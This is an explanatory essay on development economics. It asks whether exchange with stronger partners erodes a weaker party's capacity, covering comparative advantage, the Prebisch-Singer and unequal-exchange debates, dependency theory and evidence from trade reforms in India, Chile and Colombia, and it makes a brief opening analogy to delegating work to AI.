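# Does exchange with stronger partners erode capacity? Evidence from development economics and what it implies for delegating work to AI

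## What capacity is and how its loss could be detected

Development economics studies how poor countries become richer and why some do not. Much of it concerns dealings between unequal parties, such as a farming country that buys its cloth from an industrial one, a workshop that supplies a multinational firm, or a health ministry whose clinics rely on foreign money and doctors. The weaker party usually gets something it could not have made as cheaply, or at all. Since about 1950, economists have disagreed about how these dealings affect its own abilities. It may learn the work from the stronger partner, or it may fall out of practice until, after a generation, nobody remembers how to do it. People and organisations that hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar question, with far fewer years of evidence to draw on.

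Capacity is what a person, firm, state or country can do with its own skills and organisation, as distinct from what it can buy. For example, a ministry that relies on foreign doctors has the capacity to run its clinics only if it could still run them after those doctors went home.

### Capacity in a person, a firm, a state and a country

The OECD's *The Challenge of Capacity Development* (2006), a guide for aid agencies, defines capacity as the ability of people, organisations and societies to manage their affairs successfully. It compares capacity to a car's engine, brakes and tyres, and performance to safe transport, which is the reason for maintaining them. The comparison can be extended beyond the guide to taxis. A taxi passenger can make the same journey without owning a car, so an observer who counts only journeys would not notice the difference.

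For a person, capacity is skill at a particular task, such as setting a bone or drafting a budget. The guide advises aid agencies to start by asking "capacity for what?" and to look beyond individuals. People work inside organisations, which in turn operate within wider rules, incentives and power relations. A well-trained accountant adds little to a ministry that ignores its accounts. So a ministry can lose capacity even when no employee has forgotten anything, if its best people leave or its managers stop using what their staff know.

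For firms there is a sharper definition. Verhoogen, in *Firm-Level Upgrading in Developing Countries* (2023), writes a firm's output of a product as

$$Y = F(M, \lambda)$$

where M stands for everything the firm buys (materials, machines, labour) and λ for its capability, which raises output from the same purchases. The firm's know-how consists of its capabilities together with the products and techniques it knows. Skilled labour from the job market belongs in M. So a garment factory that hires a foreign pattern-cutter may sell better shirts straight away, but it has no more know-how than before unless some of hers stays when she leaves. Verhoogen keeps the word "learning" for growth in know-how, and separates it from raising quality, adopting a technique or launching a product, since a firm can do any of those with knowledge it already had.

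Economists cannot observe λ, so they mostly estimate it through total factor productivity, the part of output that measured inputs do not explain. Verhoogen thinks these estimates rest on strong assumptions that are especially unlikely to hold in many developing countries. He prefers to observe directly what firms make and which technologies they use.

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, and design and deliver policy. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), tie it to a few core functions: defending against outside threats, keeping internal order, providing the basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. These functions require three linked abilities, to extract revenue, to coerce and to administer. Many researchers use tax collection to measure overall capacity, because a government that taxes has to reach its people, keep records,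 employ agents who do not steal the money and pursue those who evade. But Hanson and Sigman insist on distinguishing inability from choice. An oil state that barely taxes anyone, for example, may be unable to collect more or may have decided not to.

State capacity does not simply rise with income. The Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter* compares Peru with Mongolia, whose incomes per head are very similar. Between 2020 and 2022, deaths exceeded the level predicted by earlier trends by 45% in Peru and 1.4% in Mongolia. Capacity can also fall in rich countries. On the World Bank's government effectiveness score, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, Britain has dropped 0.65 points since 2005 and Afghanistan 0.54. The score is based on perceptions, so some of Britain's fall may reflect a change of mood. The Observatory also distinguishes real capability from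 mimicry, where a state has the outward form of a working institution without the function. Honig, Khan and colleagues (2025) add in *State capacity* that an effective state must be able to adapt and learn as well as implement, so a ministry that can follow a donor's manual meets only part of the standard.

*The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009) compares a country's capacity to a bucket of Lego. Each brick is a capability that the country cannot import, such as a specific labour skill, a road network or a system of property rights, and the country can make only the products for which it has every brick. These capabilities cannot be observed directly, so Hidalgo and Hausmann infer them from exports. They count the products in which a country is a significant exporter, meaning that the product's share of the country's exports at least matches its share of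 world trade, and how many countries are significant exporters of each product. Malaysia and Pakistan each had 104 such products, but Malaysia's had an average of 18 significant exporters and Pakistan's had 27.5, which suggests that Malaysia had rarer capabilities. Countries whose exports were more complex than their incomes would suggest tended to grow faster afterwards.

*Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) goes further by using a computer to search for the set of capabilities that would best reproduce each country's exports. But both methods infer ability from exports, which is a weakness when studying loss. If a country stops exporting cloth, it will immediately appear less able to make cloth, even if it still has all its weavers and working looms.

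### A trade that raises income and closes an industry

The standard case for trade between unequal partners rests on comparative advantage. A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner does. Suppose a worker in the stronger of two countries can make 6 units of cloth or 3 of grain in a year, while a worker in the weaker one can make 1 unit of cloth or 2 of grain. The stronger country is more productive at both, but it gives up 2 units of cloth for each unit of grain, while the weaker country gives up only half a unit. The weaker country therefore has the comparative advantage in grain, even though it grows less per worker.

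Now let them trade one cloth for one grain, and suppose that each worker wants exactly 1 grain and as much cloth as possible.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Worker in the stronger country | 4 cloth, 1 grain | 5 cloth, 1 grain |
| Worker in the weaker country | ½ cloth, 1 grain | 1 cloth, 1 grain |

The stronger country's worker weaves all year and sells one cloth. The weaker country's worker farms all year, sells one grain, and ends up with twice as much cloth as before. Both would be better off at any price between half a cloth and 2 cloth per grain, but at all of those prices the weaker country stops making cloth.

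David Ricardo (1817), in *On Foreign Trade*, gave the argument its classic numbers. England needed the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine; Portugal needed 90 and 80. Portugal could make the cloth with fewer men than England, and Ricardo still advised it to buy English cloth and put its capital into vines. (The less productive country in his example, in both goods, was England.)

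Exchange can affect the weaker country's income, its capacity to make cloth, and its overall capacity, and much of the argument about exchange comes from people who measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. The table shows that the country's income has gone up. Its capacity to make cloth will probably go down, slowly at first, as looms rust and weavers retire without apprentices. We can't tell from the arithmetic what will happen to its overall capacity. Farmers who now grow twice the grain may become much better farmers, and the extra income may pay for schools or for machinery that someone has to learn to mend. Or there may be little left to learn about growing grain, in which case the country has given up the activity with more learning by doing (productivity growth that comes from producing and stops when production stops).

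Losing one skill is therefore weak evidence of decline, since every prosperous country has abandoned dozens of crafts. Rising income is also weak evidence of growing capacity, because a country can earn more without becoming able to do more itself. Economists who favour trade accept a version of this distinction between income and capacity. In *The Changing Nature of International Trade and its Implications for Development*, Goldberg and Ruta (2025) separate static gains, like those in the table, from dynamic gains, which change an economy's structure and institutions. They judge that the dynamic gains have mattered far more for long-run development.

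### What the weaker party has to do

Trade in goods is only one way to benefit from a stronger partner, and what the weaker side has to do differs from one way to another. To sell goods abroad, a country has to keep making something that foreigners want at a price they will pay. To work for or supply a stronger firm, people have to do specified tasks to that firm's standard. This gives them practice and perhaps instruction, but the firm chooses the tasks and can keep the interesting ones at home.

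Aid and resource revenue are both unearned income, which a government receives without taxing a productive population. To receive aid, a government must have a need and satisfy a donor, which may mean producing proposals, accounts and reports while someone else designs or staffs the programme. To collect resource revenue, it must control the ground where the oil or copper lies and have a contract with a company that can extract it.

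The four kinds of exchange overlap. A copper mine can buy from local workshops, and some aid is meant to teach. The OECD guide put technical co-operation at about a quarter of donor aid in the mid-2000s, or more than 15 billion dollars a year, most of it ostensibly meant to develop capacity. Still, it is a reasonable guess that an exchange builds more capacity if it requires the weaker party to do difficult work than if it pays that party whether or not it does such work. That guess needs to be tested, and the most obvious evidence is misleading.

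### Why correlation proves little

UNCTAD's *The State of Commodity Dependence 2025* (2025) calls an economy commodity-dependent when energy, mining and farm products make up over 60% of its merchandise exports. In 2021–2023 that was true of 95 of 143 developing economies, and of more than 80% of the least developed countries. A country with little capacity to make other things has little else to sell, so commodities can dominate its exports even if it produces few of them. These figures alone therefore don't show that exporting raw materials keeps countries poor. The same problem is plainer with aid, because donors send money to places where the state is weak. Economists call this reverse causation, meaning that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. A third factor can also drive both, as when a civil war wrecks a ministry and brings in relief agencies.

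The cleanest remedy is a randomised trial. Researchers draw lots to decide which firms receive, for example, an introduction to a foreign buyer, then compare the winners with the losers some years later. With enough firms, the two groups should differ on average only in whether they received the introduction and in what followed from it. Researchers can run such lotteries among firms, villages or students, but not to decide which countries open their ports.

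For larger questions, economists look for natural experiments, which are events that expose some places or groups to a change for reasons unrelated to their prospects. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (Nobel Prize, 2021) describes one from 1992, when New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants on either side of the border, using those in Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise. They found no loss of jobs in New Jersey.

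An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation that helps to separate cause from correlation when people choose their own exposure. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used one to estimate how an extra year of school affects earnings. A simple comparison gave about 7%, but people who stay in school differ from those who leave. Angrist and Krueger therefore used season of birth as the instrument. American pupils could leave school at 16 or 17, and those born early in the year reached that age with less schooling. Dividing the effect of season of birth on earnings by its effect on schooling gave an estimate of about 9% per year of school. This estimate holds only for people whose schooling the leaving-age rule changed, since a pupil bound for university would have stayed on anyway. The method also assumes that season of birth affects earnings only through schooling.

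That last assumption is shaky in applications to whole countries. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, discuss a study by Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer that used geography as an instrument for trade, because location affects how much countries trade. Frankel and Romer found that trade raises income but conceded that their approach could not identify how. Location may also affect income through climate or disease, which would make the instrument invalid.

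Bernhofen and Brown instead studied Japan, which had kept itself almost closed for over 200 years when Western powers forced it open in the 1850s. Within seven years it went from nearly no trade to virtually free trade. They asked how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–1853 to buy what trade would have let it consume, and found an upper limit by valuing its net imports at pre-opening prices. The same method can be applied to the table above, where cloth used to cost 2 grain in the weaker country. A worker there imports 1 cloth, worth 2 grain at the old price, and exports 1 grain, for a gain of 1 grain on an original income worth 2. Japan's gain was at most 8 or 9% of its GDP (the value of everything an economy produces in a year), far below an earlier estimate of up to 65%.

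This is about as good as evidence on a whole country gets, but it covers only income. Bernhofen and Brown chose trade data from the late 1860s to the mid-1870s because Japan had not yet begun to import foreign production technologies. Their choice isolates the gain from comparative advantage and leaves out the later change in what Japanese firms could do.

To detect a loss of capacity, a researcher needs to find exposure to a stronger partner that the weaker party's own prospects did not cause, and then measure what that party can do unaided. The second step is harder because unaided ability is clearest when the partner withdraws, and few studies cover a withdrawal. DFID's *How to note capacity development*, written for staff of Britain's former aid ministry, warned that without attention to countries' ability to manage their own affairs, the benefits of aid would stop once programmes ended.

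Kvangraven (2020), in *Beyond the Stereotype*, argues that dependency theory is about how relations between economies evolve over time, so regressions that compare countries at a single date cannot test it. This objection is fair for those regressions but weaker against studies that follow an exposed region for decades. Even those studies compare places within one world economy, though, so they could miss a harm common to all of them.

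Three views lead to different predictions. The dependency view, which Kvangraven defends, holds that the world economy tends to widen the gap between strong and weak countries, because exchange on unequal terms confines weaker countries to forms of production that keep them weak. The openness view holds that contact with stronger partners builds capacity through larger markets, better inputs and know-how the weaker side picks up. The third view attributes the damage to unearned income, which lets a government fund itself without developing the ability to tax and serve a productive population.

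## The dependency view: unequal exchange keeps the weaker party weak

The dependency view began as an argument about prices. In the 1940s, the standard advice to poor countries was that they could share in industrial progress without building industries. As factories in Britain and the United States grew more productive, their goods would get cheaper, and a country that sold coffee or copper would receive more machinery for each tonne. Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the United Nations, argued in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (1950) that this had not happened. He divided the world into an industrial centre and a periphery that supplied it with food and raw materials. He thought that the centre was keeping its own productivity gains and taking some of the periphery's.

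### Falling prices for raw materials

Prebisch's evidence came from British trade records, which showed how many manufactured goods a fixed quantity of raw materials would buy.

| Period | Manufactures obtainable (1876–80 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1876–80 | 100 |
| 1896–1900 | 87.1 |
| 1911–13 | 85.8 |
| 1921–25 | 67.3 |
| 1926–30 | 73.3 |
| 1936–38 | 64.1 |
| 1946–47 | 68.7 |

He explained the fall by what happens to wages over booms and slumps. In a boom, raw-material prices rise faster than the prices of manufactures, so the periphery does well for a while. But workers in the centre use the boom to win higher wages and resist cuts when the slump comes, so the income of farm and mine workers in the periphery, who have no strong unions, falls instead. Raw-material prices therefore lose more ground against manufactures in each slump than they gained in the boom before it. Hans Singer, who published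 a similar thesis in the same year, put more weight on demand. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials.

An example in Prebisch's report shows how unevenly the gains from higher productivity can be shared. Suppose output per worker rises by 20% in farming and 60% in industry. If prices fall in line with costs, farmers and factory workers can each buy 40% more finished goods. If factory incomes instead rise by 80% and farm incomes by 20%, factory workers can buy 68% more and farmers only 12% more.

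The farmers gain even in the bad case, so this is a complaint about how two parties divide the benefits of progress. Connecting it to capacity takes a further argument, and Prebisch and Singer each supplied one. Prebisch argued that a country with less income to spare saves less and so buys less machinery. Singer's argument is more relevant here. He thought an industry's most valuable effect was on skills, education and inventiveness in the country around it, and that a country exporting raw materials missed this. Neither man wanted countries to withdraw from trade. Prebisch wanted more of it, because exports paid for the machines that industry needed.

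The British price figures have several weaknesses. They don't account for improvements in manufactured goods, as Prebisch admitted, so a buyer in 1938 may have received fewer machines but much better ones. Britain's import prices also included freight, so when steamships made shipping cheaper, coffee could cost less in London without the grower in Brazil receiving any less. The decline was also uneven, since the ratio hardly moved between 1896 and 1913 and then dropped by more than a fifth across the First World War.

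A deeper problem is that lower raw material prices would not mean that anyone was worse off if prices had fallen because farms and mines had become more productive. The United Nations study behind Prebisch's table dismissed this possibility, arguing that living standards had risen faster in industrial countries, but conceded that it had almost no statistics on productivity.

In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (2010), David Harvey, Neil Kellard, Jakob Madsen and Mark Wohar used far longer price series, tracking 25 commodities, some of them from 1650. The prices of 11 fell relative to manufactures over all or part of the period, and none of the other 14 showed a significant rise. This is decent support for Prebisch and Singer over the very long run, but more than half of the commodities had no clear trend, and a country cannot know in advance whether the commodity it exports will be one whose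 relative price falls.

*Terms of Trade and North-South Relations* (Keller, 2026) uses United Nations trade records to build price indices. Between 1962 and 2025, the price of mining exports rose by 500%, while prices across the world economy rose by 700%, so a tonne of ore lost about a quarter of its buying power. Fuel gained buying power, mainly because OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, forced up prices in the 1970s. Keller notes that findings about price trends depend heavily on the period chosen, and instead examines how much prices matter. If mining prices had followed fuel prices, sub-Saharan Africa could now own foreign assets worth 14 times its yearly GDP, after subtracting what it owes. It is instead a net debtor, by 43% of GDP.

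The simulation leaves the rest of the world economy as it was, which is hard to believe, since buyers faced with copper at those prices would have used less of it or found substitutes. But it does show that bargaining power over a price can be worth an enormous amount. Whether the money would have built anything is another matter, and oil exporters, who did get their price rise, are the obvious place to look. (The third view of exchange, which blames unearned income, starts from their experience.)

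### Paying in hours

In the 1960s and 1970s, the argument shifted from the prices of traded goods to the labour used to make them. Arghiri Emmanuel, a Greek economist working in France, argued that unequal wages made trade unequal. Suppose that a machine part made in the North and a sack of coffee grown in the South each take 10 hours of work, and that wages are the only cost. The North pays €20 an hour and the South €2. Investors can move their money to wherever it earns most, so the profit rate becomes the same in both places, say 10%. The part then sells for €220 and the sack for €22. To buy one part, which took 10 hours to make, the South has to sell ten sacks, which took 100 hours to produce.

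The mechanism depends on equal profits. Competition passes the saving from low wages on to coffee drinkers, so the plantation owner does not become unusually rich. If Southern wages doubled, a sack of coffee would cost €44 and five sacks would buy the part.

The South may still be better off with this trade than without it. In the previous section's cloth and grain example, a unit of grain took half a year's work in the weaker country, and the cloth it bought took a sixth of a year's work in the stronger one. The weaker country gave three times as much labour as it got, but still ended up with twice as much cloth as it could have made alone. Emmanuel's idea of unequal exchange concerns fairness and how much more the weaker party could earn on other terms. By itself, it does not establish whether that party is losing abilities.

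Modern estimates of unequal exchange are very large. Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour (2024), in *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy*, used tables that trace every hour of work behind a finished product, so a phone sold in Paris includes the miner's hours as well as the assembler's. In 2021 the North imported 906 billion hours of Southern labour and sent back 80 billion, a ratio of 11 to 1. The net flow of 826 billion hours equals a year's work by 369 million people. The imbalance extends to high-skilled labour: on average since 1995, the North has imported four times as much of it from the South as it has exported. Southern workers earned 87–95% less than Northern workers at the same skill level.

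The study converted hours into money using the Northern wage for the same level of skill, a choice that has drawn most of the criticism. In the coffee example, a sack might take 10 hours only because the growers lack machinery, while a Northern farm could produce one in 2. Ten sacks would then save the North 20 hours of its own work, not 100. At €20 an hour, the North's net gain would fall from €1,800 to €200. The study's hours are safer to quote than its money values, because *Author Correction* (Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour, 2026) had to replace two charts of money values over time that were not adjusted for inflation.

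Reddy and Lazardi (2026) press this objection in *No drain, no gain?*, arguing that the estimates assume Southern workers are as productive as Northern ones and export a similar mix of goods. Without those assumptions, they argue, the method yields no fair price against which to measure a loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a study sympathetic to the idea of unequal exchange, puts the centre's gain in 2022 at 8.8 trillion dollars with productivity gaps included and 3.1 trillion without them, so nearly two-thirds of the total depends on how one treats productivity.

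Hickel and his co-authors have a partly convincing reply. Economists usually measure productivity by the money value of what a worker produces. If Southern prices are low because Southern exporters are weak, their workers will look unproductive however much they produce, so using that measure to justify the prices would be circular. Much export work in the South also uses modern equipment, and Hickel and his co-authors cite evidence that workers in such industries produce at least as much per hour as Northern workers. Firms move production south because labour is cheaper per item, not just per hour.

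The reply about modern equipment works well for a phone factory but less well for farming, where the imbalance is greatest and the North imports 120 times as many hours of labour as it exports. The reply concerns the export industries, whereas the method counts all the labour upstream of an export, including that of farmers with hand tools. Output can also be compared physically, for example in kilograms of maize per hour, without using prices. Until someone does this across many products, the hours are a reasonable description of who does the world's work, but the dollar totals depend mostly on the prices chosen. *Imperialist appropriation in the world economy* (Hickel, Dorninger and colleagues, 2022) puts the drain for 2015 at 10.8 trillion dollars at Northern prices and 4.2 trillion at global average prices. *Plunder in the post-colonial era* (Hickel, Sullivan and Zoomkawala) used an earlier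 method based on exchange rates, which gave about 2.1 trillion for the same year. *Unequal exchange is not primarily about monetary value* (Hornborg, 2025) would drop the money figures and measure only physical flows.

Hickel and colleagues write that trade drains 9–16% of the South's productive capacity each year, by which they mean hours that people could have spent building homes or staffing hospitals. The loss of those hours matters, but it is different from a loss of ability, because an hour spent on an export order can teach a worker a great deal or nothing. *Value capture and value production in the world economy* (Rotta, 2025), which uses a Marxian method, estimates that China gave away more value than any other country between 2000 and 2014. Over the same years, China became the world's largest manufacturer. If giving away labour eroded ability, China should have been the worst affected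 country.

Reddy and Lazardi find something similar across many countries. Once they control for the usual influences on growth, countries with a larger measured drain do not grow more slowly, and often grow faster. The previous section's warnings about correlation apply here, since a country that is growing fast for other reasons will probably export more and so record a larger drain. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect from the theory. The country groupings also favour the theory. Hickel and his co-authors define the North by the International Monetary Fund's list of advanced economies, which now includes South Korea and Taiwan. Countries that catch up are moved out of the South, so the South can seem to make no progress even when some of its members have caught up.

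One part of the reply concerns capacity directly. Hickel and his co-authors argue that when Southern producers use slower methods, it is often because wages are so low that they have no reason to buy machinery. Cheap labour would then be both a cause and a result of low productivity, and firms would never learn to run the better machines. This is plausible, but counting hours cannot show whether it is true. Researchers could test it by following firms after a sharp rise in wages.

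### Contact as a cause of underdevelopment

Other dependency writers made claims about ability from the start. Andre Gunder Frank, a German-American economist who worked in Chile, argued in the 1960s that contact with richer countries had produced underdevelopment, which was not the condition in which all countries began. According to Hanbury Lemos and Hickel's summary in *Open veins* (2026), Frank held that the core countries took the periphery's surplus, meaning what was left after people had met their basic needs, and so deprived the periphery of the means to develop. Poor countries lost both the surplus they produced and the larger one they could have produced under other arrangements.

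Frank predicted from this that a poor region would develop fastest when its ties to the centre were weakest. He pointed to the two world wars and the depression between them, when Latin America could not get its usual imports and built factories to replace them. Prebisch had noticed the same thing. But the loss of imports also sheltered local producers from competition, so it is unclear whether industry grew because the drain stopped or because producers were sheltered. The two explanations lead to different policies, since a government can protect an industry with tariffs without cutting off the rest of its trade.

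The Brazilian economist Theotônio dos Santos gave the definition of dependence that most later writers quote. In 1970 he wrote that dependence is a situation in which the economy of some countries is "conditioned by the development and expansion of another". He thought its form changed over time, and Hesketh (2025), in *Towards a New Dialectics of Dependency Theory*, sets out his three eras. In the first, colonial powers controlled trade. From the late nineteenth century, foreign capital financed mines and plantations that produced for export. After the Second World War, multinational firms set up factories in Latin America to sell to Latin Americans.

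The last era is the most interesting for capacity because local factories now made the goods. Governments had promoted these factories to reduce imports and partly succeeded, but Hesketh reports the common criticism that the policy merely moved the dependence from consumer goods to the machines that made them. A country in that position can assemble refrigerators but still has to import the press that stamps their doors. If the supplier of presses withdrew, the factory would run only until its press wore out. This dependence is very close to a lack of capacity as the previous section defined it.

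Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later president of Brazil, and the Chilean historian Enzo Faletto rejected Frank's view that dependence meant stagnation. They argued that a dependent country could industrialise and grow if the state, local business and foreign firms formed a workable alliance, and called this associated dependent development. Who gained would depend on the balance between social classes inside the country. Their theory is more believable than Frank's, since Brazil was visibly growing, but it is harder to refute because it allows dependent countries either to grow or to stagnate. We therefore cannot judge from income whether dependence does harm, and have to examine what the country has learned to do.

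These disagreements were sharp, and Kvangraven thinks the school was easy to dismiss partly because readers wrongly took individual theorists to speak for all of it. She treats dependency theory as a research programme with four shared elements: a global and historical approach, a theory of why capitalism tends to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, a study of what each country produces and how, and a focus on the limits a country faces because it is on the periphery. Many other schools share one or two of these, but she considers the combination distinctive. She concedes that weak work in this tradition can be circular.

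The programme has recently found new readers, above all in Latin America. Roberts (2025), in *Introduction*, opens a special issue of the journal *Alternautas* on the revival and sees close parallels with the 1960s, as Latin America loses industry and returns to raw-material exports while China and India move into more complex manufacturing. A 2022 English translation of Ruy Mauro Marini, a Brazilian Marxist, and a 2024 reissue of Cardoso and Faletto have helped the revival. The old split between reformers and revolutionaries continues. Nievas and Piketty (2025), in *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations*, used trade and payments data going back to 1800 to study imbalances between rich and poor regions. Developing Economics' *COOPT, EMPTY, EVISCERATE* (2025) criticised them for treating inequality as a set of distortions that reform could correct, rather than as something built into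 the market itself.

Hesketh argues that left-wing governments in Latin America have relied on mining and farm exports as heavily as their opponents, and so have kept their countries in the peripheral role that dependency theory set out to end. Hanbury Lemos and Hickel estimate that in 2020 the North took a net 935 million tonnes of materials and 53 billion hours of labour from Latin America, and that the region lost more metal, land and plant and animal products per person than China or the rest of the South. The region's loss of industry is better evidence of declining capacity than the tonnage, since a country can export a lot of ore and still be good at other things. But several forces could have closed the region's factories, including Chinese competition, a form of contact with a stronger partner that Frank did not have in mind.

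### Foreign investment and the problem of definition

If dependence now works through multinational firms, countries with more foreign capital should grow more slowly. Volker Bornschier and Christopher Chase-Dunn tested this in *Transnational Corporations and Underdevelopment* (1985). They separated new foreign investment from the stock built up over earlier years. Countries with more new investment grew faster, but those with a large existing stock grew more slowly. They concluded that foreign firms boosted growth briefly but did lasting damage. For some years this was the dependency view's best statistical evidence.

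Glenn Firebaugh, an American sociologist, showed in 1992 that the result could come from simple arithmetic. Suppose two countries each receive $10 million of new foreign investment in a year, and one already has a stock of $50 million while the other has $100 million. Foreign capital grows by 20% in the first and 10% in the second. If faster capital growth leads to faster economic growth, the first economy will grow faster, and a regression that holds new investment constant will give the stock a negative coefficient. The stock is the denominator of the investment rate, so it appears harmful even if every dollar of it does some good. When he reanalysed the data, Firebaugh found that foreign investment helped growth, though less than domestic investment did.

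William Dixon and Terry Boswell replied in 1996 with another measure, foreign capital as a share of all capital, and again found harm, but Firebaugh found none using the same measure. The original finding is now weak evidence for the dependency view. The finding that foreign capital brings a smaller benefit than domestic capital still matters, because it fits a mild version of that view, in which a foreign-owned factory adds to output but buys less locally and passes on less know-how than a domestic one would. National growth rates are too crude to show whether this happens, so studies of individual firms and their suppliers are more useful.

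In 1975 the economist Sanjaya Lall raised a more basic problem, and Roberts still lists him among the critics whose objections led to the theory's decline. Lall argued that dependence can explain poverty only if dependent countries have features that other countries lack, and those features hold them back. He could not find any. Heavy foreign ownership does not set dependent countries apart, because Canada and Belgium relied on foreign investment more than India or Pakistan did. Neither does importing technology, because many rich countries also import most of theirs.

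Kvangraven would presumably answer that no single feature defines the periphery. That deals with Canada, but it risks the circularity she warns about, because if a country counts as dependent only when it also fails to develop, dependence cannot explain the failure. It would be safer to say that a country depends on foreign firms, in the sense that matters for capacity, to the extent that it could not do the work if they left. Belgium might then rely heavily on foreign owners but hardly at all on foreign engineers, while a poorer country with far less foreign investment might be unable to keep its one refinery running if foreign firms left.

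## The openness view: contact with stronger partners builds capacity

In the 1960s, South Korea exported things like fish, plywood and wigs. Its new factories ran on foreign machines and often on foreign designs, and they sold much of their output to Americans and Japanese. It was a dependent country by almost any definition in the previous section. Forty years later it was building ships, cars and memory chips, and taking orders away from the countries that had taught it the work. Supporters of openness think this is what usually happens when a country lets it. The weaker side starts out relying on others and gradually learns. (South Korea also protected and subsidised its own firms, so opponents of free trade claim it too.)

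The openness view goes well beyond comparative advantage. The workers in the cloth and grain example got richer by doing more of what they already knew how to do, which raises income once. Ossa (2025), in *Trade and Development*, follows the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Marc Melitz in separating that one-off gain from two effects on innovation, which can raise the growth rate. World markets change how much a firm earns by innovating, and they spread knowledge. The four channels to examine are larger markets, better inputs, tougher competition, and ideas that travel with goods and people.

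### Larger markets and imported inputs

A larger market makes expensive technology worth buying. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 and saves $1 on every shirt it sews. A firm that expects to sell 300,000 shirts at home over the machine's life should keep its old equipment. If it can also sell 700,000 abroad, the machine will save $1 million, twice its price. The firm then buys the machine, and someone has to learn to run and repair it.

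Supporters of openness less often mention that the same arithmetic can work against a firm. If it loses a third of its home sales to foreign shirts and exports nothing, it has even less reason to buy the machine. This channel therefore favours firms that manage to export. Only studies of individual exporters can show how much they learn from exporting.

Cheaper materials and machines make more products profitable for a firm, and new ones let it make products it could not make before. The best evidence comes from India, which had one of the most restrictive trade regimes in Asia, with average tariffs above 80% in 1990. In 1991 it ran short of foreign currency, partly because the Gulf War had pushed up the price of oil. It borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, which required trade reform, and by 1996 the average tariff was 39%.

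Goldberg, Khandelwal and colleagues (2010), in *Imported Intermediate Inputs and Domestic Product Growth*, treated these cuts as a natural experiment. The government acted quickly, with little debate, and cut the highest tariffs most, so the size of an industry's cut depended on an old tariff schedule rather than on the industry's prospects. The researchers found no link between the cuts and growth in firms' product ranges, output or research spending before the reform. They ended their study in 1997 because tariff changes after that did follow industries' past performance, which suggests political influence.

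For each industry they calculated an input tariff, which is the average tariff on its inputs, weighted by how much of each it uses. If a quarter of a product's inputs face a 10% tariff and the rest face 20%, its input tariff is 17.5%. They followed 2,927 mostly large firms, which the law required to list their products in their annual reports. A fall of 10 percentage points in the input tariff increased the number of products a firm made by 3.2%. The average fall was 24 points, which implies 7.7% more products. Firms' product ranges grew by 25%, so lower input tariffs account for about 31% of the growth. Lower prices on familiar inputs contributed to the effect, but much of it came from inputs that firms could not get before the reform.

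This design is strong, but what it shows about capacity is less clear. By Verhoogen's definition, a firm that launches a product using better inputs has not necessarily learned anything. If the imported resin stopped arriving, the firm might have to stop making its new plastic pipe. Goldberg and her co-authors also found that lower input tariffs raised research spending and productivity, which suggests that some firms were building their own know-how, but the inputs were never cut off to test this. The result may also apply only to countries that start out very closed. When Costa Rica cut its tariffs, newly imported varieties made up only a small share of its imports and brought little gain.

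### Competition and ideas

Competition can raise an industry's productivity without anyone learning anything. Suppose one workshop makes 10 shirts a day per worker and another makes 4, and each employs 100 people. A tariff keeps the price of shirts high enough for both to survive. When the government removes the tariff, the slower workshop closes. If all its workers move to the better one, output rises from 1,400 shirts a day to 2,000, and the newcomers can pick up better methods. If none of them finds work, output falls to 1,000. Average output per worker in the industry rises from 7 to 10 either way, so it is a poor guide to the country's capacity.

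In 2002 Nina Pavcnik, who also worked on the Indian study, published a study of Chilean factories between 1979 and 1986. Chile had just replaced tariffs that often exceeded 100% with a uniform rate of 10%. She found that productivity grew 3–10% more in plants that competed with imports than in plants whose products rarely cross borders. Overall manufacturing productivity rose by 19% over the period. About two-thirds of this came from production shifting to more productive plants, and the rest from improvement in the average plant.

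The gains within plants are better evidence of capacity, because the people there were producing more with what they had. But those gains may have been a one-off, as when a manager who has been under little pressure finally fixes a machine that jams. Chile also had a deep recession in 1982, and comparing the two groups of plants accounts for it only if it hit both equally hard.

Colombia's reform allows a cleaner comparison because it cut tariffs by different amounts in different industries. *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, a study of Colombian manufacturing plants, found that low productivity became more likely to force a plant to close as foreign competition grew. The reform also raised productivity in surviving plants.

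Ideas are the channel with the largest potential gains, because any number of firms can use the same idea at once. A mechanic who takes apart an imported pump may work out how to make one, and the original manufacturer still knows how. But he will learn little from the pump about how to organise the factory that made it. That knowledge mostly moves with people, such as an engineer who leaves a foreign firm for a local one. Goldberg and Ruta (2026), in *The Narrowing Path*, point to Chinese carmakers in joint ventures with foreign firms, whose quality improved as workers changed jobs and as the partners used the same suppliers. It is hard to measure how much of this goes on, because firms can copy ideas without a recorded payment. Copying also requires existing skill, so the countries with the most to learn may be the least able to do it.

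### Do countries that open up grow faster?

Studies of factories miss the people who end up outside them, so the openness view also needs evidence on whole countries. The best-known attempt to provide it is *Does Trade Cause Growth?* (Frankel and Romer, 1999), which uses the geographic instrument described earlier. The paper uses features such as distance, size and shared borders to predict how much each pair of countries would trade, then adds up the predictions for each country and tests whether countries in good positions to trade were richer. It found that a country whose trade was larger by 1% of GDP had an income 0.5–2% higher. The effect was large but only moderately statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for much of it.

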